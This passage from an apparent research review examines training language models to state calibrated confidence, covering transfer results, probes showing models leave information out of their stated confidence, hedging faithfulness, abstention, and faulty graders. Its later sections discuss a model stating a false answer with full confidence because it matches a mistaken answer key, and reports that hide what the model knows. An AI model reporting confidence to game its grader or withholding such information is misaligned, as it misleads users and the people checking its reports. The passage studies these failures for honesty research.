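| RLCR, mathematics | Qwen2.5-7B | 0.26 → 0.10 | 0.47 → 0.67 | 0.49 → 0.25 | 0.52 → 0.60 |
| CalibSFT and RLCR, mathematics | Qwen3-8B | 0.32 → 0.09 | 0.73 → 0.86 | 0.52 → 0.18 | 0.64 → 0.71 |
| Yaldiz and colleagues, common sense | Qwen3-8B | 0.15 → 0.11 | not given | 0.05 → 0.02 | not given |
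| Rewarding Doubt, trivia | Llama-3-8B | 0.35 → 0.02 | 0.59 → 0.86 | 0.37 → 0.20 | 0.53 → 0.65 |
| ConfTuner, HotpotQA | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.48 → 0.04 | 0.69 → 0.74 | 0.23 → 0.13 | 0.57 → 0.66 |
| LACIE, HotpotQA | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.48 → 0.30 | 0.69 → 0.72 | 0.23 → 0.22 | 0.57 → 0.60 |
| Wu, Liu and colleagues, mathematics | Qwen3-4B | 0.63 → 0.18 | 0.72 → 0.90 | 0.82 → 0.46 | 0.56 → 0.70 |

These rows don't show which method is best, because the models, questions and starting points differ, and Wu, Liu and colleagues used a smoothed version of ECE. But AUROC on new questions never exceeds 0.71, well below Assistant B's 0.81. Some failures are also not visible in the averages. Rewarding Doubt improved AUROC on both medical exam questions and common-sense questions, but it lowered ECE only on the medical questions, from 0.45 to 0.11. On the common-sense questions, ECE rose slightly, from 0.28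 to 0.29.

The Brier score is a simple check of whether a model's reported confidence is good enough to use. Lower scores are better, and a model that always says 50% scores 0.25, whatever its accuracy. After training on mathematics, RLCR scored 0.28 on new questions in Damani and colleagues' experiment and 0.31 in Wang and colleagues', so a constant 50% would have served the average user better. CalibSFT scored 0.23. After training on HotpotQA, RLCR scored 0.21, so the training questions may matter as much as the reward.

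Wu, Liu and colleagues make the most ambitious claim about transfer. They trained Qwen3-4B on mathematics alone, with the same reward as RLCR, and tested it on SimpleQA. They describe its calibration as comparable to that of Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok-4, two much larger commercial models from 2025. Its calibration error was 0.46, close to Gemini's 0.45, but Grok-4's was 0.31 and GPT-5's was 0.10. Qwen3-4B got only 5.8% of the questions right. Training had greatly reduced its overconfidence, but if nearly all of the remaining error was overconfidence, its average confidence was still about 52%, roughly nine times its accuracy.

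Training the model to state its confidence seems to carry over to unfamiliar questions better than training a separate estimator. Damani and colleagues trained a second model to predict whether answers were right. It beat plain RLCR on familiar mathematics problems, with an AUROC of 0.78 against 0.67, but did worse on unfamiliar questions, at 0.55 against 0.60. Bani-Harouni and colleagues found a similar pattern with a probe of the model's internal activity. The probe had a slightly lower ECE than their own method on trivia, but a higher one on medical questions, at 0.21 against 0.11.

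### Larger models and real events

The largest model trained in these experiments was Qwen3-30B, and the commercial models were only prompted, not trained. The results therefore don't show how much scoring-rule training would improve today's leading models, some of which already distinguish their right answers from their wrong ones well.

A small trained model can judge a larger model's answers better than the larger model does, though. Li and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B to state a confidence for answers written by GPT-4o. Over five datasets, Llama's confidences had an average ECE of 0.097 and an AUROC of 0.63, compared with 0.164 and 0.59 for GPT-4o's own. They also used a small model's confidence to decide which of its answers to send to GPT-4o for correction. For the same number of corrections, accuracy was up to 9.3% higher with ConfTuner's confidence than with the untrained model's.

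For forecasts of real events, a proper score can be the whole reward, because the model doesn't choose what happens. In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) trained a 14-billion-parameter model on questions that had since been resolved. With seven forecasts averaged for each question, it matched the accuracy of OpenAI's much larger o1 and was better calibrated. This is the nearest equivalent to training a weather forecaster, and the forecasts are checked against what happened rather than against someone's answer key.

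## Are calibrated reports honest reports?

A calibrated confidence report can still be dishonest. Calibration compares stated confidence with outcomes, but an honest report must match what the model's own information supports, which is close to what Murphy called consistency. A model's actions can also conflict with its stated confidence, for example when it answers a question despite reporting a confidence that implies it should decline.

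Assistant C reports 70% confidence in every answer and is perfectly calibrated. But suppose again that C can tell 50 easy questions, on which it has a 90% chance of being right, from 50 hard ones, on which it has a 50% chance. Giving 70% for all of them hides this difference, which C could have reported. A user with a threshold of 0.8 would check all 100 answers, although they could have relied on the 50 answers to the easy questions.

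Honest reports can also be badly calibrated. If all of A's information supports 90% confidence, "90%" is an honest report, even though only 70% of A's answers are right.

### What propriety proves

Under a proper scoring rule, a forecaster who has a belief and maximizes the expected score does best by reporting that belief. But training with that rule may not turn a language model into such a forecaster. Training strengthens whatever reporting habits scored well on the training questions, and different habits can score equally well.

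Suppose C's easy training questions are all about geography and its hard ones are all about dates. C could learn to judge how well its information supports each answer, or it could learn to say 90% for geography and 50% for dates. Both habits have an expected Brier score of 0.17 on these questions, so they earn the same expected reward. But if C learned the habit based on topic, it would still say 90% on obscure geography questions.

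A proper score penalizes C's constant 70%, which scores 0.04 worse than either habit. But reinforcement learning can reward only the reports a model produces, so a model that always says 70% is never rewarded for a better report.

One could argue that a good score is enough for honesty if the stated number scores as well as any number that could be derived from the model's information, on both familiar and unfamiliar questions. Such a report would leave out none of that information, and it wouldn't matter how the model produced it. Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, instead want a model's wording to match its intrinsic confidence rather than an external verdict on whether the answer is true.

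The choice between these standards matters most when nobody can test the model on every kind of question. A confidence score that depends on the model's internal state may stay informative on new topics, while one based on learned topic averages may not.

### Where the stated number comes from

There is good evidence that stated confidence has an internal source. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) studied mainly Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, and examined its activations, the internal numbers it computes at each token. They found a confidence signal just after the answer, before the model had read the request for a rating. When they replaced these activations with ones from a low-confidence answer to another question, the model stated lower confidence, although its own question and answer hadn't changed.

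The answer's token probabilities explained only 10% of the variation in stated confidence, while the model's activations just after the answer explained 38%. The stated confidence therefore seems to reflect some evaluation of the answer beyond how likely its text was.

But a model's stated confidence can come from an internal state and still be an inaccurate report of it. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) traces inflated confidence to a compact circuit in the model and reports that intervening on this circuit substantially improves calibration.

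### Information the number leaves out

If a probe of a model's activations predicts its errors better than its stated confidence does, the model may have information that it isn't reporting. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) tested this on an 8-billion-parameter model trained by reinforcement learning to forecast real events. The model's stated confidence had an ECE of 0.093, compared with 0.044 for a probe.

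That result is weaker evidence of hidden information than it looks. The probe and the stated number separated right forecasts from wrong ones about equally well, with AUROCs of 0.756 and 0.758. The researchers had trained the probe on outcomes, which taught it how often the model was right. Recalibrating the stated number on the same outcomes might have worked just as well.

Their test on mathematics is more convincing. They trained Qwen3-8B with a method that rewards calibrated confidence, then tested it on 580 attempts at contest problems. A probe had an AUROC of 0.929, compared with 0.865 for the best alternative, which used token probabilities. The model's stated confidence did no better than 0.865, so it still left out useful information after training aimed at calibration.

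*Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) cites similar findings, in which probes had AUROCs of 0.6 to 0.8 on questions where stated confidence was near chance. It attributes the gap to a failure to transmit an internal signal.

Whether this gap amounts to dishonesty depends on what counts as the model's information. Sarfati and colleagues trained the mathematics probe on about 4,000 problems with known answers, so it may have found a pattern that the model never uses. If everything a classifier can extract counts as the model's information, a model could be judged dishonest because of a pattern that has no effect on its behaviour. A stricter definition would count only information that affects the model's behaviour, such as whether it answers.

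### Accuracy on familiar questions, consistency elsewhere

In *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) examined what models learn when trained to predict their own accuracy. They used ten small open models and multiple-choice questions about science, medicine and arithmetic. Each model predicted its accuracy on a question before answering it. After training, the prediction came from a linear probe instead of a written number, and the training minimized the prediction's squared error.

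The researchers defined accuracy on a question as the probability that the original model gave to the correct option. They also measured how consistently it would choose the same option:

consistency = 1 − H / ln M,

where M is the number of options and H is the entropy of the model's probabilities for them. Consistency is 1 if the model always picks the same option and 0 if it picks at random. A model that gives 97% to one wrong option and 1% to each of three others has a consistency of 0.88 and an accuracy of 0.01.

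Before training, the models' stated confidence barely correlated with their accuracy (0.04). After training, the correlation was 0.73 on topics left out of the training data, although part of the gain may come from reading confidence from a probe instead of a stated number. The table shows what the predictions of one model, Qwen3.5-9B, followed most closely.

| Test questions | Correlation with accuracy | Correlation with consistency |
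| --- | --- | --- |
| Arithmetic, similar to the training questions | 0.99 | 0.84 |
| Medicine, on topics unlike the training topics | 0.81 | 0.94 |

On many medical questions, the model reliably chose the same wrong option and greatly overestimated its accuracy. Models trained on arithmetic showed the same change within a single test, where their predictions tracked their accuracy on new arithmetic questions but tracked how consistently they chose the same answer on science and medicine questions.

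Yax and colleagues argue that a model has access to its own beliefs but not to the truth, so consistency is the best guide it has on unfamiliar questions. If so, high confidence in a firmly held false belief is honest, even though it misleads the user. On familiar questions, the trained model is more like an outside observer who has seen its past results. Using those results isn't dishonest either, but a model that is well calibrated because of them may be poorly calibrated on other subjects.

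Training left the adapted models unable to answer questions, so the experiment shows only what a model can learn about its accuracy when reporting confidence is its only task. A chatbot that both answers questions and reports its confidence might learn something different.

### Does the wording match the model's uncertainty?

Yona and colleagues tested words instead of numbers. For a reply that makes one claim, their measure is

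faithfulness = 1 − |decisiveness − intrinsic confidence|.

Another language model estimates a claim's decisiveness, which is how likely a reader would think the claim is to be true, based on its wording. Intrinsic confidence is the share of the model's 20 further answers that don't contradict the claim. If a model says without hedging that someone was born in 1961, and 12 of the 20 answers are compatible with that, decisiveness is 1 and intrinsic confidence is 0.6, so faithfulness is 1 − |1 − 0.6| = 0.6.

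To compare models, the researchers gave every level of intrinsic confidence equal weight, so a model that always sounds certain scores 0.5. The 2024 GPT and Gemini models scored 0.52 to 0.57 when they weren't asked to express uncertainty. The best score when models were asked to was 0.70.

Later models showed the same weakness. In *MetaFaith*, Liu, Yona and colleagues (2025) tested 16 models on ten sets of questions. Average faithfulness ranged from 0.36 to 0.54 without special instructions and from 0.50 to 0.62 with the best simple prompt for each set. Prompts that asked models to reflect on their own certainty improved faithfulness by up to 61%. *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) extends this work to models that write out their reasoning and notes that even heavy prompt engineering hasn't solved the problem.

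Trying to improve calibration can make wording less faithful. Liu and colleagues applied two methods meant to align confidence with accuracy, and faithfulness fell from 0.51–0.62 to 0.10–0.29. A third method, temperature scaling, had little effect on faithfulness or improved it. None of these methods trains the model on a scoring rule, so the result doesn't show that such training would reduce faithfulness.

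Developers can also train for faithfulness directly. In *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025) took models' own answers, added hedges that reflected how much those answers varied, and trained the models on the hedged answers. This changed how the models expressed their answers without changing how often they gave each one. The training target is the model's own variability, so it doesn't depend on which answers are right.

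That is also the main weakness of using agreement among samples to judge honesty. Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, asked two models 100 trivia questions. For four of one model's nine wrong answers and two of the other's eight, three further samples all agreed with the wrong answer. A model that gave these answers without hedging would look faithful, even if its activations contained signs that something was wrong.

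### Rewording the prompt and changing the answer

An honest confidence report should stay about the same when only the wording of the prompt changes, and should usually change when the answer does. Xia and colleagues tested both properties with ten ways of estimating confidence, 11 models and four sets of questions. They reworded the instructions in ten ways, for example by replacing "answer the question" with "provide an answer to the question". On two of the sets, SciQ and PopQA, the standard deviation of stated confidence in the same answer was only 0.01 to 0.02.

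The researchers then sampled ten answers to each question and compared stated confidence in the most common and least common answers. After allowing for variation among answers with the same meaning, the difference was just 0.03 on SciQ and 0.07 on PopQA.

Such a small difference can make the reports contradict each other. Suppose a model answers "1912" eight times and "1915" twice, and states 90% confidence each time. The two answers can't both be 90% likely, because the probabilities of incompatible answers can't add up to more than 100%. Here, "90%" seems to describe the question instead of the answer.

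A confidence score can look good even if it depends only on the question. Xia and colleagues simulated an estimator that used only each question's difficulty, and it had an ECE of 0.01 and an AUROC of 0.83.

The real models' stated confidence left out some of the information they had about the particular answer. When the researchers asked a model whether an answer was true and measured the probability it gave to the word "True", the difference between common and rare answers rose to 0.18 on SciQ and 0.25 on PopQA. This probability also separated right answers from wrong ones better than stated confidence did, with AUROCs of 0.73 and 0.80 compared with 0.64 and 0.66.

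Small changes in prompt wording can still matter to users. Meyer and colleagues asked their two models again for confidence in the same answers, using equivalent prompts. Their reported confidence changed by 0.043 to 0.084 on average, which reversed 4% to 9% of the decisions of a user with a threshold of 0.8.

### Do models act on the confidence they state?

In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) told ten models the penalty for a wrong answer and let them decline to answer. A right answer scored 1 point, a wrong one lost λ points, and declining scored 0. A model should therefore answer only when its confidence is at least λ/(1 + λ), which is 91% for a penalty of 10 and 99% for a penalty of 100.

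As the penalty rose from 0.1 to 100, the models' stated confidence hardly changed. Honest reports should stay the same, because a penalty doesn't affect whether an answer is right. But the models also kept answering almost every question. On Humanity's Last Exam, with penalties of 10 or more, their choices about whether to answer matched their stated confidence between 12% and 62% of the time. Telling the models to use their confidence when making that choice made almost no difference.

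The researchers then applied the rule to the stated confidences. All ten models scored better on the exam, and GPT-5-nano improved from −0.688 to −0.004 on a scale adjusted for the size of the penalty. The confidences therefore contained information that the models had not used. They were still poorly calibrated, with ECEs between 0.47 and 0.85, and every model would have scored better by declining every question.

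Matching words and actions isn't enough for honesty either. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the highest rate of agreement, 62%, partly because its high stated confidence (85% on average) more often justified answering. A model that always claimed certainty and always answered would have perfect agreement, even if its information supported only 50% confidence.

Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, found a closer connection. They gave GPT-4o 1,000 multiple-choice questions, first without and then with an option to abstain. It abstained on 56.6% of them in the second round. Its confidence in the first round, calculated from token probabilities, predicted which questions it would abstain on, with an effect about ten times as large as that of question difficulty. In all four models they analysed, stated confidence helped to predict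 abstention even after accounting for token probabilities.

The researchers also changed the activations of Gemma 3 27B directly. The model abstained on 66.5% of questions when they pushed the activations towards low confidence, and on 7.0% when they pushed them towards high confidence. This suggests that an internal confidence signal helps to cause abstention. However, they found the signal by comparing cases where the model strongly preferred answering to abstaining with cases where it preferred answering only slightly, so the signal may partly represent a tendency to abstain rather than confidence in the answer.

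The two experiments are easier to reconcile if models can act on a confidence threshold but struggle to work one out from a penalty. Wang and colleagues gave the models only the penalty. In their final test, Kumaran and colleagues gave them the threshold itself, and the models used their confidence to apply it. Even then, the wording mattered. With the original prompt, Gemma abstained on fewer than 5% of questions until the threshold reached 80%, so the researchers tried 20 paraphrases and kept the one that worked best.

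A model that fails to turn a penalty into a threshold makes a decision-making mistake, but its stated confidence could still be honest. The results of the betting test by Ghosh and colleagues are harder to explain this way. Models sometimes refused favourable bets on answers they had rated at least 90% likely to be correct, as if their real confidence were lower.

### When the grader is wrong

A scoring rule can compare stated confidence only with the grader's marks. Training therefore rewards the model for predicting those marks, even when they are wrong.

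Suppose a grader accepts all 70 of C's right answers and 10 of its 30 wrong ones. C's measured accuracy would then be 80%, although its true accuracy is 70%.

| C's stated confidence | Brier score from the grader's marks | Brier score from the truth |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 70% | 0.17 | 0.21 |
| 80% | 0.16 | 0.22 |

Training on these marks would teach C to say 80%. A test that used the same grader would then find C perfectly calibrated.

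More generally, suppose the grader marks a wrong answer as right with probability f and a right answer as wrong with probability g. If an answer has probability q of being right, the best stated confidence under a strictly proper rule is

q(1 − g) + (1 − q)f.

If both error rates are 10%, this equals 0.1 + 0.8q. The model does best to state about 89% for an answer that is 99% likely to be right, and 14% for one that is 5% likely to be right. It should never state more than 90%, so a user who needs 95% confidence would check every answer. If the errors are random, a developer who knows how common they are can solve the formula for q.

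Systematic errors in an answer key are more dangerous than random ones because they can change the model's answer as well as its confidence. Suppose a key gives Sydney as the capital of Australia. Under RLCR, which rewards correctness minus the squared confidence error, "Sydney, 100%" scores 1 and "Canberra, 100%" scores −1. A model that has learned to predict the key therefore scores highest by giving the false answer with full confidence. Training on more questions with the same kind of error would only make the model better at predicting the key.

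Errors in answer keys are a practical problem. Meyer and colleagues audited the benchmark for errors before measuring how well confidence predicted correctness. Adding a second grader helps only if it makes different mistakes from the first. *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* (2026) describes agreement without accuracy as a blind spot in evaluations without an answer key.

A model trained by a faulty grader isn't necessarily dishonest. If the grader's errors have led it to believe that Sydney is the capital of Australia, it is sincerely wrong. Its report is dishonest if its information still supports Canberra but it says "Sydney, 100%" because that answer earns a reward.

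### What would count for or against honesty

Low calibration error on a benchmark is weak evidence of honesty, because C can achieve it while withholding information about which answers are more likely to be right. A better test would compare answers with the same stated confidence. If a probe trained on other topics could divide those answers into a group that is right 90% of the time and a group that is right 50% of the time, that would be evidence against honesty. The evidence would be stronger if C also declined the less accurate group when given the option, because it would then be using information that it had left out of its report.

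If neither a probe nor C's own choices could separate the answers, an honest 70% would be the more plausible explanation, though a better probe might still find a difference.

Researchers could also change an internal confidence signal and check whether the model's stated confidence and willingness to answer change together. The two experiments on Gemma 3 27B changed stated confidence and abstention separately. If one change shifted both by matching amounts, including on unfamiliar topics, that would be evidence that the model's reports are honest. If it shifted only the model's decisions, the stated confidence would probably have another source.

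Researchers could test whether a model is reporting the truth or predicting its grader by using questions that the grader is known to get wrong. They would ask each question once in the format of the training test and once as an ordinary request, then let the model bet on the true answer, with the bet settled by an independent check. Suppose the grader wrongly takes Sydney to be the capital of Australia. If the model answered "Sydney, 100%" in the test but bet on Canberra, its stated confidence would be dishonest, even if it looked well calibrated to the grader.
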